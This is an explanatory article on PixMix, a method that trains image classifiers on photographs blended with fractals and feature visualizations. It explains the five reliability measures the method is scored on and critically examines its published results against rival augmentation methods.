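# PixMix: training image classifiers on pictures mixed with fractals to improve several safety measures at once

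## The five safety measures and the trade-offs between them

PixMix is a method for training image classifiers that blends ordinary training photographs with fractals and other intricate pictures, so that the model learns from more unusual images than photographs alone provide. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *PixMix*, a December 2021 preprint with seven authors, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley. Six of the seven wrote a workshop version (2021) for the machine learning conference NeurIPS that month, and the conference version (2022) appeared in June 2022 at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

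A classifier that does well on a standard test can still fail on a blurry picture, or give a confident answer about a kind of object that was not in its training data. Earlier remedies for one kind of failure tended to make another worse. In the workshop abstract, the authors called PixMix "the first method to comprehensively improve safety measures". By the conference, they were calling it "near Pareto-optimal", a term explained below.

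An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture a probability for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest probability is its answer, and that probability is its confidence. During training, the network sees many labelled photographs, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers to make the right labels more probable. Data augmentation means randomly altering those photographs while keeping their labels, for example by flipping a picture of a cat left to right. The PixMix experiments use three collections of images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have 10 and 100 classes, and each contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 pixels square. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The baseline on all three is a network whose only augmentation is random cropping and flipping.

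The word "safety" in PixMix's title comes from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda that appeared a few months earlier and shares two authors with PixMix. The agenda divides the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Robustness includes resistance to adversaries and to unusual events. Monitoring includes anomaly detection, which can warn a human operator, and calibration, which helps the operator judge when to override the model. PixMix's "safety measures" are tests of how reliably a classifier behaves. They don't cover alignment (building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values) or systemic safety (using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks).

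### How each measure is scored

Corruption robustness is accuracy on damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Researchers are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because they are meant to represent unforeseen damage.

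The score is the mean corruption error (mCE, lower is better), and it means different things on different collections. On CIFAR it is a plain error rate averaged over corruptions and severities, as Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, explain. On ImageNet there is an extra step. Fog hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. With E for the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

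$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50, the network in PixMix's ImageNet experiments, scores about 78 with baseline training, which does not mean that it gets 78% of the images wrong. AlexNet gets about 79% of them wrong, and multiplying back through its published error on each corruption puts the ResNet-50 at roughly 62%.

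Prediction consistency measures whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the picture changes slightly, regardless of whether that answer is correct. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-P to test this. It contains short sequences of more than 30 frames covering ten kinds of change, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the chance that two neighbouring frames get different answers, P(f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1})). For noise, where the frames have no natural order, each frame is compared with the clean original. Dividing the flip probabilities by AlexNet's and averaging gives the mean flip rate (mFR, lower is better). The baseline ResNet-50 scores 58 on ImageNet-P, which corresponds to its answer changing in about 8% of comparisons. PixMix also uses the label mFR for the CIFAR versions, but those figures are raw flip percentages.

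Adversarial robustness is a classifier's resistance to deliberate changes to its input. The attacker knows the model and looks for the most damaging small change to each image, so this measure concerns the worst case, while corruption robustness concerns average performance under accidental damage. In the PixMix experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues use an attack called projected gradient descent. At each of 20 steps, it computes which direction to change each pixel to increase the model's loss, makes the change, and reduces any change that exceeds the limit. The limit is 2/255, so no colour value may move by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. The score is the error rate under attack. It is reported only for CIFAR because every method they tested on ImageNet fell to zero accuracy under this attack, so ImageNet has only four of the five measures.

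A model is calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error is

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\left[\left(P(Y=\hat{Y}\mid C=c)-c\right)^2\right]}$$

where C is the confidence, Ŷ the model's answer and Y the truth. In practice one sorts the test predictions by confidence, cuts them into bins (of 100 predictions each in the AugMix experiments) and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose half of a model's predictions carry confidence 0.9 but are right only 70% of the time, while the other half carry confidence 0.6 and are right 60% of the time. The squared gaps are 0.04 and 0, so the error is the square root of 0.5 × 0.04, or about 14%. A low score says nothing about skill, since a model that guesses at random and reports suitably low confidence is nearly perfect by this measure. The headline CIFAR figures for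 PixMix are calibration errors on the corrupted images, where overconfidence is usually worse than on clean ones.

For anomaly detection, the model scores each image by how unusual it looks. The simplest score is how low the model's confidence is. AUROC is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. It is the only one of the five measures where higher is better. The PixMix figure is an average over seven sources of anomalies: two kinds of random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers, and two collections of scenes. Most of these are very different from anything in CIFAR-10, and results can differ for anomalies that are more similar to it.

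Two further ImageNet test sets check whether robustness extends beyond the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, and both report plain error rates. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) noticed that a training augmentation can resemble a test corruption without copying it. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something very like motion blur. They wrote 30 new corruptions, kept the ten least like ImageNet-C as judged by a network's internal features, and matched their average difficulty to ImageNet-C's for a baseline model. The baseline did about as well on the new test set, ImageNet-C-bar, as on ImageNet-C, but the error of AugMix, an augmentation method, rose from 49.2% to 52.4% because some of its earlier gain had come from resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. ImageNet-R, which Hendrycks,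 Basart and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. A standard ResNet-50 gets 7.9% of ordinary photographs of those classes wrong and 63.9% of the renditions.

### The methods PixMix had to beat

Most of the methods compared with PixMix are also augmentation methods. Cutout blanks out a random square of the image. Mixup averages two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and weights their labels by area. AutoAugment searches for the combination of standard edits that gives the best accuracy on held-out data. AugMix runs copies of an image through short random chains of such edits and averages the results. SIN (Stylized ImageNet) adds copies of the training photographs repainted in the style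 of artworks, which makes texture a less reliable clue. Outlier Exposure instead trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a large extra collection of unrelated pictures.

### Why the measures seemed to conflict

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) provided the most direct evidence before PixMix in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*. They trained one large network on CIFAR-100 in many ways and scored each version on several tests. Their measures differ a little from PixMix's. The attack takes a single step with a larger limit (8/255), calibration error is an average gap instead of a root-mean-square one, and anomaly detection is scored by the error rate at the best threshold. All numbers below are percentages, and lower is better.

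| Training method | Clean images | Under attack | Corruptions | Calibration | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.5 | 84.2 | 45.1 | 8.0 | 18.1 |
| Cutout | 16.5 | 91.1 | 51.7 | 7.7 | 28.7 |
| Mixup | 15.6 | 63.9 | 42.8 | 7.9 | 39.1 |
| CutMix | 14.2 | 88.9 | 49.8 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| Added Gaussian noise | 19.5 | 85.1 | 42.0 | 9.8 | 25.2 |
| Adversarial training | 26.9 | 51.8 | 51.9 | 8.7 | 28.1 |
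| Cutout + ShakeDrop + label smoothing | 13.5 | 69.6 | 43.9 | 1.5 | 18.4 |

Every method in the table does worse than the baseline on at least one measure. Mixup improves robustness to attacks and corruptions but more than doubles the anomaly detection error. CutMix lowers that error but makes the classifier less robust to attacks and corruptions.

The last row, though, makes it hard to treat this as a general rule. It combines Cutout with ShakeDrop, which adds randomness to the network's internal signals during training, and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain about the right class. That combination beats the baseline on every measure in the table except anomaly detection, where it is worse by about a third of a point. Chun and colleagues did not measure prediction consistency, so their table does not show whether the combination would improve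 that too. Still, a method that came close to an all-round improvement had already been published, and Hendrycks and colleagues did not compare PixMix with it.

The trade-off is starker with adversarial training, which at every step finds the worst small change to each training image and trains the network on the altered version. In the AugMix experiments, this raised the average error on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.4% to 17.3%. On ImageNet, according to the PixMix paper's appendix, clean error rose from 23.9% to 45.5% and mCE from 78.2 to 92.6, while AUROC for anomalies fell from 79.7% to 69.8%. However, mFR improved from 58.0 to 38.5. Adversarial training therefore improves consistency too, and the workshop abstract's claim that it "only improves adversarial robustness" is too strong.

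There is a theoretical reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy on unaltered inputs (clean accuracy) and accuracy under attack. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that the two conflict in a toy problem. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and a great many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. Averaging the weak features gives more than 99% accuracy because their individual noise cancels out. But an attacker can reverse the correlation in every weak feature with a tiny change, and the averaging classifier then gets less than 1% right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is safe from such small changes, but its accuracy is at most 95%. In general, if the strong feature matches the label with probability p, a classifier with clean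 accuracy of at least 1 − δ can have accuracy under attack of at most δp/(1 − p). At p = 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99% allows no more than 19% under attack.

The proof may not apply to photographs. It depends on a setting where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, and Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge the common assumption that such a classifier does exist for real images, with human vision as the usual example. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, scored 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities and found few trade-offs; accuracy and adversarial robustness even tended to rise together. Yet when they compared adversarially trained models with their ordinary counterparts, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74. These findings are compatible because a comparison across hundreds of models includes the effect of changes that improve most qualities at once, such as more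 training data, while a matched comparison shows the effect of one technique on accuracy. Hesse and colleagues left out anomaly detection because the result depends on the choice of detector, so their study cannot settle the conflict that was most visible in Chun's table.

### Pareto improvement and Pareto optimality

The PixMix paper examines whether a Pareto improvement is possible. The term comes from economics and here means that a method is better than a baseline on at least one measure and worse on none. A method is Pareto-optimal if no competing method is a Pareto improvement over it.

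A method can be Pareto-optimal without being a Pareto improvement over the baseline. CutMix has the lowest anomaly detection error of any method Chun and colleagues tried, so no other method in their table matches it on every measure, which makes it Pareto-optimal among them. But it is not a Pareto improvement, because it handles corruptions worse than the baseline. Conversely, a method could be a Pareto improvement by slightly beating the baseline on every measure, yet not be Pareto-optimal because another method beats it on all of them.

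Pareto optimality in the strict sense is easy to achieve, since a method qualifies if it alone ranks first on any one measure. Hendrycks and colleagues use "near Pareto-optimal" in a looser but more demanding sense, to mean that PixMix usually ranks first on ImageNet and occasionally second. The ML Safety Newsletter's description, "no major reliability tradeoffs", is a weaker claim still, because it allows minor ones. A Pareto improvement over the baseline allows none, so PixMix would not qualify if it did worse on even one measure.

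## Making the pictures and training on them

PixMix changes only the training images. The network, labels and training algorithm are standard, so any gain on the five measures has to come from the extra pictures or from how PixMix blends them in.

### The mixing set

The mixing set, the collection of extra pictures, contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations. A fractal is a pattern that contains smaller patterns resembling the whole. Computers can generate fractals from formulas, but producing varied ones would be a research project in itself, so Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded theirs from hand-picked collections on DeviantArt, an art-sharing website. A feature visualization is a picture computed to make a chosen part of a neural network respond strongly. The feature visualizations come from OpenAI Microscope, an online library of such pictures, and show what the first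 layers of several networks respond to, which is simple things such as edges, colours and textures.

Hendrycks and colleagues link to the whole set as a single archive from their code repository, and TorchUncertainty's *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.fractals* includes a function that downloads the same pictures from Google Drive. It is less clear whether a company may use them. The set comes with no licence information, according to the TorchUncertainty documentation, and Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) note in *MoireDB* that some of the fractal art is under copyright.

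### The mixing procedure

Each time the training program loads a photograph, PixMix makes a new version of it in three steps:

1. With a 50% chance, it applies one ordinary augmentation, such as a rotation. Otherwise it starts from the photograph as it is.
2. It picks a number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4, all equally likely.
3. In each round, it takes either a freshly augmented copy of the photograph or a picture from the mixing set, with equal chances. It then blends this into the current image, by addition or multiplication, again with equal chances.

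The result keeps the photograph's label, because a fractal does not belong to any of the classes.

There are 13 ordinary augmentations. Five change the picture's geometry by rotating it, or by shearing or shifting it along either axis. Four redistribute its shades through autocontrast, equalizing, posterizing (using fewer shades) and solarizing (inverting the brightest pixels). The other four adjust colour, contrast, brightness and sharpness. Contrast and brightness are also among the ImageNet-C corruptions.

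These rules leave 10% of images untouched, since half skip the first step and a fifth of those get no mixing rounds. The chance that all K rounds use copies of the photograph is 0.5 to the power K. Averaged over the five possible values of K, that is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625)/5, or about 39%. The other 61% of images contain a fractal or a feature visualization. Over 100 passes through the training data, each photograph therefore appears about ten times unaltered and about 61 times with a picture from the mixing set blended in. PixMix averages two mixing rounds per image. AugMix can need up to nine operations, which makes it slower.

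The arithmetic of the blending is in PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, a version of PixMix for a library of anomaly detection tools. Its developers describe much of the code as "directly taken or adapted" from the original repository. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Let x be a pixel of the current image and y the matching pixel of the incoming one, with weights a and b. Addition gives

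$$\frac{a(2x-1)+b(2y-1)+1}{2}$$

and multiplication gives

$$\frac{(2x)^a\,(2y)^b}{2}$$

A mid-grey incoming pixel (y = 0.5) has no effect in either formula, because 2y − 1 is then 0 and 2y is 1.

The code draws new weights, a and b, for every round, using a setting called β. Half the time, it draws a from the distribution Beta(β, 1) and b from Beta(1, β), which produce numbers between 0 and 1 with averages of β/(β+1) and 1/(β+1). At β = 3, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25. If the weights equal these averages, the photograph's pixel is 0.8 and the fractal's is 0.3, addition gives (0.75 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.675. Multiplication gives 1.6^0.75 × 0.6^0.25 / 2, or about 0.63. The code draws the two weights independently, so they need not add up to 1.

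The other half of the time, a is 1 plus a draw from Beta(1, β), and b is the negative of another such draw, so a averages 1.25 and b averages −0.25. This raises the photograph's contrast and subtracts the fractal, so the fractal's bright areas darken the image. For the same two pixels, addition now gives 0.925, and multiplication gives 1.02, which the code clips to 1.

The negative weights conflict with the written description of the method, in which Hendrycks and colleagues call their weights "conic", meaning that none is negative. But the PyTorch-OOD code derives from theirs, and its multiplication formula includes a safeguard against dividing by zero that is needed only if b can be negative. The original design probably includes negative weights, and "conic" is probably a mistake. With negative weights, a averages 1 and b averages 0 across the two cases, so addition leaves a pixel unchanged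 on average, before any cutting back. In the example, 0.675 and 0.925 average to 0.8, the photograph's value.

PyTorch-OOD's version of PixMix implements only five of the 13 ordinary augmentations: equalizing, autocontrast, posterizing, rotation and solarizing. It also passes its strength setting of 3 directly to the image functions, so every rotation is three degrees in the same direction, and solarizing turns a picture almost completely into its negative. The original repository is the better choice for reproducing the published results.

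### Training recipes

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues train a 40-4 Wide ResNet, a network with 40 layers that are four times the usual width, for 100 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, starts at 0.1 and falls along a cosine curve. The network randomly drops 30% of certain internal signals during training, and a weight decay of 0.0005 pulls its weights slightly towards zero. PixMix uses at most k = 4 rounds and β = 3.

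For ImageNet, the researchers start with a ResNet-50 that has already had ordinary training and train it for 90 more passes through the data, because methods that make training harder may take longer to show a benefit. The learning rate starts at 0.01, and the network processes 512 images at a time. Here β is 4, which lowers the typical weight of the incoming picture from 0.25 to 0.2. The repository also offers a version trained for 180 passes.

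The exact settings matter little. Hendrycks and colleagues tried all nine combinations of k = 2, 3 or 4 and β = 3, 4 or 5 on CIFAR-100. Error on clean images ranged from 19.7% to 20.3%, and mCE, the average error on corrupted images, ranged from 30.5% to 31.6%, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. More rounds and a smaller β each always lowered mCE slightly, so the strongest mixing they tried, k = 4 and β = 3, gave the lowest mCE. They did not test whether stronger mixing would lower it further.

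PixMix also works alongside other augmentation methods. Adding CutMix on CIFAR-100 lowered the calibration error from 8.1% to 6.0% but slightly raised mCE, from 30.5% to 30.9%.

### What each ingredient contributes

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with parts of PixMix removed or replaced. All numbers below are percentages, and lower is better except for AUROC, the anomaly detection score. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the program blends in both augmented copies of the photograph and the pictures named.

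| Pictures blended in | Clean error | mCE | Error under attack | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline, no mixing) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Copies of the photograph only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Dead leaves (overlapping random squares) | 21.3 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 15.8 | 81.8 |
| Noise with the statistics of photographs | 20.7 | 36.1 | 94.4 | 15.9 | 85.8 |
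| Output of StyleGAN, an image generator | 20.4 | 37.3 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 83.7 |
| FractalDB (black-and-white fractals) | 20.3 | 33.9 | 98.2 | 12.0 | 82.5 |
| Real photographs | 19.6 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
| DeviantArt fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 | 95.5 | 8.7 | 88.9 |
| Feature visualizations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 91.5 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
| Fractals and visualizations (default) | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |
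| Default pictures, no copies | 20.6 | 31.1 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 89.7 |
| Visualizations computed during training | 21.1 | 31.4 | 90.6 | 12.7 | 86.7 |

Most of the gain on corruptions does not require fractals. Blending in altered copies of the photograph cuts mCE from 50.0% to 34.1%, and adding the default pictures lowers it to 30.5%. Using the default pictures without the copies gives 31.1%. Because either ingredient alone produces most of the gain, the credit cannot be divided cleanly between them.

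The pictures matter more on other measures. Copies alone barely change the error under attack, while the default set lowers it by about four points. The default set also has roughly half the calibration error of copies alone. Leaving out the copies improves calibration and anomaly detection a little further but worsens every other measure in the table.

Mixing with dead leaves, statistical noise, StyleGAN images or real photographs gives a higher (worse) mCE than mixing with copies alone. FractalDB lowers mCE by only 0.2 points. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023), a successor to PixMix, trained PixMix three times on this task and found that mCE varied by about that much (one standard deviation) by chance. FractalDB and StyleGAN images also raise the error under attack above the baseline's, so PixMix would not be a Pareto improvement with either as its mixing set.

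Combining the two default sources, fractals and feature visualizations, avoids the weakness of each. Feature visualizations alone give the lowest mCE of any set in the table, but slightly higher clean error than the baseline. Fractals alone keep clean error at 20.3% and give better calibration, but they help much less against attacks.

The visualizations come from trained networks, so they might pass on some of what those networks learned, an effect known as knowledge distillation. To check this on ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues used visualizations only from a ResNet trained on ImageNet, the same architecture and data as the classifier they were training. The mean corruption error (mCE) was 64.3, lower than with the default set (65.8) or with fractals alone (68.2), so the gain does not depend on a different kind of network or on extra data.

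That check does not settle the matter for CIFAR. According to Matsuo and colleagues, the networks behind the visualizations learned mostly from ImageNet, so a CIFAR classifier might be picking up information from ImageNet's photographs. The last row of the table is reassuring, because the visualizations in that experiment came only from the network being trained, and it still reached an mCE of 31.4% and the lowest error under attack. However, calibration was worse than with the default set, and computing new visualizations throughout training is much slower.

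### Is structural complexity the reason?

Hendrycks and colleagues credit the results to structural complexity, the degree of organized pattern in an image. Earlier augmentations vary images, for example by shifting them, or make them more random by adding noise. Pure noise takes the longest possible description, because nothing in it repeats, but it has hardly any organization. Fractals are highly organized, and the fractal dimension is a popular measure of structural complexity. Hendrycks and colleagues add that fractals have some of the contours and junctions that people use to recognize scenes, and that random processes rarely produce these.

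The idea grew out of work on pretraining, in which a network learns from one collection of images before training on another. In 2020, Hirokatsu Kataoka and colleagues introduced FractalDB and showed that pretraining on its computer-generated fractals could beat pretraining on many collections of hand-labelled photographs. A year later, Manel Baradad and colleagues found that other artificial images could work better than FractalDB. Hendrycks and colleagues read that study as evidence that complexity and diversity matter, while Huang and colleagues cite it for naturalism and diversity.

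Jacob Steinhardt, one of PixMix's authors, thinks complexity deserves more attention in AI safety. He finds it plausible that control over an AI system depends on how complex its supervision is, since simple supervision leaves the system's behaviour undetermined in too many situations. PixMix supports this idea only loosely, because it makes the input images more complex but leaves the supervision in the narrow sense, one label per image, as simple as before.

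The ablations are also weak evidence for the hypothesis, because they compare sets of pictures without measuring each set's complexity. The DeviantArt fractals beat FractalDB on nearly every measure, but they are also in colour, and people chose them for being visually interesting. Any of these differences could explain the result.

Later experiments cast doubt on the hypothesis. Matsuo and colleagues kept PixMix's procedure but replaced its pictures with moiré images, which are grey patterns made by overlaying up to three sets of concentric circles. A centre and a spacing are enough to define each set. On CIFAR-100, the mCE was 30.9% with moiré images, against 33.3% with the DeviantArt fractals and 30.3% with feature visualizations. Without an agreed measure of complexity, almost any picture that works could be called complex after the fact, including moiré images, since their overlapping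 circles produce intricate patterns.

Their results for individual corruptions also fit poorly with a single scale of complexity, because different pictures seem to protect against different kinds of damage. On images blurred as if through rough glass, the error was 39.8% with moiré images and 60.4% with fractals. On images damaged by JPEG compression, fractals did better than moiré images, with 36.7% against 41.5%. On Gaussian noise, feature visualizations did much better than fractals, with 31.2% against 43.4%.

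The strongest counter-evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who tried six sets of pictures in IPMix, which blends patches as well as whole images. They used CIFAR-100 and the same type of network as Hendrycks and colleagues. The mCE ranged only from 28.4% to 29.2%. Dead leaves were 5.7 points worse than the default set in PixMix, but only 0.3 points worse in IPMix. Automatically drawn contours gave the lowest mCE. Calibration error varied more, from 2.8% with IPMix's own fractals to 5.4% with FractalDB. Huang and colleagues still attribute part of their success to the structural complexity of fractals, but their comparison suggests that the choice of pictures matters much less when the mixing is more varied.

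A theoretical analysis of another successor suggests why the pictures might be interchangeable. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *S²-FracMix*, treat the blended-in fractal as a random disturbance Δ that averages to zero. For small disturbances, the average training loss g on an image x is then, in simplified form,

$$\mathbb{E}[g(x+\Delta)] \approx g(x)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

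where H describes how sharply the loss curves around x, and Σ is the covariance of the disturbance, meaning how its pixels vary together. The extra term pushes the network towards a loss that stays flat in the directions in which fractals vary. Only Σ depends on the fractals, so any pictures with the same covariance would have the same effect, however simple they were. PixMix's addition step fits the zero-average assumption, because the weight b averages 0. Its disturbances are often large, however, and the approximation is less reliable there.

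## What the original experiments show

PixMix outperformed baseline training on every measure Hendrycks and colleagues reported, on all three image collections. The table compares PixMix with the baseline and with the strongest rival on each score in their main comparison. Calibration error is for corrupted images. Lower is better for every score except AUROC.

| Images | Score | Baseline | Best rival | PixMix |
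|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Clean error | 21.3 | 19.6 (AutoAugment) | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Corruptions (mCE) | 50.0 | 35.4 (AugMix) | 30.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency (mFR) | 10.7 | 6.5 (AugMix) | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Error under attack | 96.8 | 95.6 (AugMix) | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Calibration error (RMS) | 31.2 | 13.0 (Mixup) | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 77.7 | 90.3 (Outlier Exposure) | 89.3 |
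| ImageNet | Clean error | 23.9 | 22.4 (AutoAugment) | 22.6 |
| ImageNet | Corruptions (mCE) | 78.2 | 70.9 (SIN) | 65.8 |
| ImageNet | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | 61.0 | 55.0 (Mixup) | 44.3 |
| ImageNet | Error on renditions | 63.8 | 58.5 (SIN) | 60.1 |
| ImageNet | Consistency (mFR) | 58.0 | 52.7 (AugMix) | 51.1 |
| ImageNet | Calibration error (RMS) | 12.0 | 6.5 (SIN) | 6.3 |
| ImageNet | Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 79.7 | 84.8 (SIN) | 85.7 |

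The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. PixMix cut mCE from 26.4% to 9.5%, the flip rate from 3.4% to 1.7%, error under adversarial attack from 91.3% to 82.1% and calibration error from 22.7% to 3.7%. It also raised AUROC for anomaly detection from 91.9% to 97.0%, though Outlier Exposure again did better, with 98.4%. AugMix matched PixMix's flip rate.

### Corruptions

The gain on ImageNet-C is uneven. Averaging the published scores within each family of corruptions gives these figures, on the scale where AlexNet is 100:

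| Corruptions | Baseline | AugMix | SIN | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (3 kinds) | 79.3 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 52.0 |
| Blur (4) | 82.5 | 76.3 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| Weather (4) | 72.3 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| Digital (4) | 79.3 | 72.3 | 71.5 | 69.3 |

Noise corruptions make up a fifth of the test but account for 44% of PixMix's total gain. PixMix lowers the three noise scores by 25 to 29 points, where lower is better, and the four blur scores by 2 to 6. It therefore helps much less with camera shake or poor focus than its overall score suggests, and AugMix and SIN both handle blur better. Without the noise corruptions, PixMix would score 69.3 and AugMix 71.4, which would shrink PixMix's lead from about five points to two.

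PixMix's largest lead is on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of ten corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose because they differ from those in ImageNet-C. This is good evidence that the method is not merely suited to the standard test. However, Mintun and colleagues did not try to avoid corruptions that resemble fractals. Plasma noise, concentric sine waves and single-frequency noise all lay a pattern over the whole picture, as PixMix does during training. Error on each of these three falls by 29 to 38 points, and together they account for 60% of the gain. On the other seven corruptions, average error falls from 52.4% to 43.0%, still clearly better than Mixup's 47.3%.

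### Prediction consistency

On CIFAR-100, PixMix roughly halves how often the classifier changes its answer. The improvement on ImageNet is smaller, from 58.0 to 51.1, and several methods in the paper's appendix do better. ANT, which trains on noise designed to be as harmful as possible, scores 48.0. EDSR, which distorts training images by passing them through a second network with randomly altered settings, scores 44.6. Adversarial training scores 38.5 when it limits the change to each pixel, and 29.2 when it limits the overall size of the change.

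Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the noise-trained methods owe much of their strength to the noise sequences in ImageNet-P, and that PixMix is the steadiest method on the other sequences. The second claim is almost certainly wrong. They give no PixMix scores for individual kinds of change, but the mFR is the average of ten scores, so PixMix's ten add up to about 511. EDSR's eight scores outside noise add up to 375. For PixMix's eight to add up to less, its two noise scores would have to average more than 68, well above the baseline's 58.5, which is hard to believe of a method that handles noise so well. To beat the better version of adversarial training, they would have to average more than 136.

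### Adversarial robustness

PixMix's weakest result is its accuracy under attack, which roughly doubles, but only from 8.7% to 17.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.2% to 7.1% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 classifier gets 95.8% of unaltered images right, but an attacker can still defeat it most of the time.

The attack is also mild. Its limit is 2/255, while one of the adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the appendix was trained against changes of up to 8/255. PixMix would be even less accurate under a larger limit. The statement that every method has zero accuracy on ImageNet presumably covers only the main comparison, because the network trained against 8/255 should keep some accuracy at 2/255. The paper gives no attack scores for adversarially trained networks on any of the three datasets, so it does not compare PixMix with the standard defence under attack.

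PixMix therefore improves this measure without making a classifier safe to use where someone might attack it.

### Calibration

The calibration results are much stronger. PixMix shrinks the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 31 percentage points to 8 on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, and from 30.9 to 8.9 on the CIFAR version of the C-bar corruptions. On ImageNet, the calibration error falls from 5.6% to 3.6% on ordinary photographs, from 20.7% to 5.8% on ImageNet-C-bar and from 19.7% to 11.0% on renditions. PixMix's calibration error also grows more slowly than the baseline's as the corruption gets more severe.

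Some other methods come close to PixMix on individual test sets. SIN has a calibration error of 6.5% on ImageNet-C, against PixMix's 6.3%, but 14.0% on ImageNet-C-bar. Mixup has an error of 7.3% on ImageNet-C but 44.6% on renditions, more than twice the baseline's. PixMix is the only method in the main comparison that stays at or below 11% on all four ImageNet test sets. This consistency is useful because an operator who relies on a model's confidence rarely knows in advance what kind of unusual image will turn up.

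### Anomaly detection

PixMix made networks better at detecting anomalies, which surprised Hendrycks and colleagues. Outlier Exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on strange images, while PixMix trains it to label a cat blended with a fractal as "cat". One would expect PixMix training to make a network treat strange images as normal and become worse at flagging them.

The experiments do not show why PixMix improves several safety measures at once. One possibility is that heavy blending makes some training images very hard to classify, so training penalizes the network for being too confident about them and it learns to be less confident when the evidence is poor. The improvement in calibration fits this explanation, but none of the experiments tests it directly.

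The size of the gain depends heavily on which anomalies one counts. The paper breaks the scores down in only one experiment, where the normal images come from Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-18 that had already learned these scenes and trained it for ten more passes through the data, with either PixMix or Outlier Exposure. These are the AUROC scores:

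| Anomalies | Baseline | Outlier Exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Rademacher noise (each value is −1 or 1) | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| Scenes of 69 other kinds | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
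| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Average without noise and blobs | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

PixMix raises the average over all seven sets by 23 points and nearly matches Outlier Exposure. But about 84% of that gain comes from the two kinds of noise and the blobs. The baseline does worse than random guessing on two of these three sets, which leaves a lot of room to improve. On the four sets of real pictures, PixMix gains 6.5 points and Outlier Exposure gains 13.3.

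The last set, unfamiliar kinds of scene that resemble the familiar ones, is the hardest. PixMix gains less than a point on it, and Outlier Exposure does little better. The CIFAR averages include the same three artificial sets among their seven, so the rise from 77.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-100 may also come more from noise and blobs than from real objects. How much more can't be determined without scores for each set.

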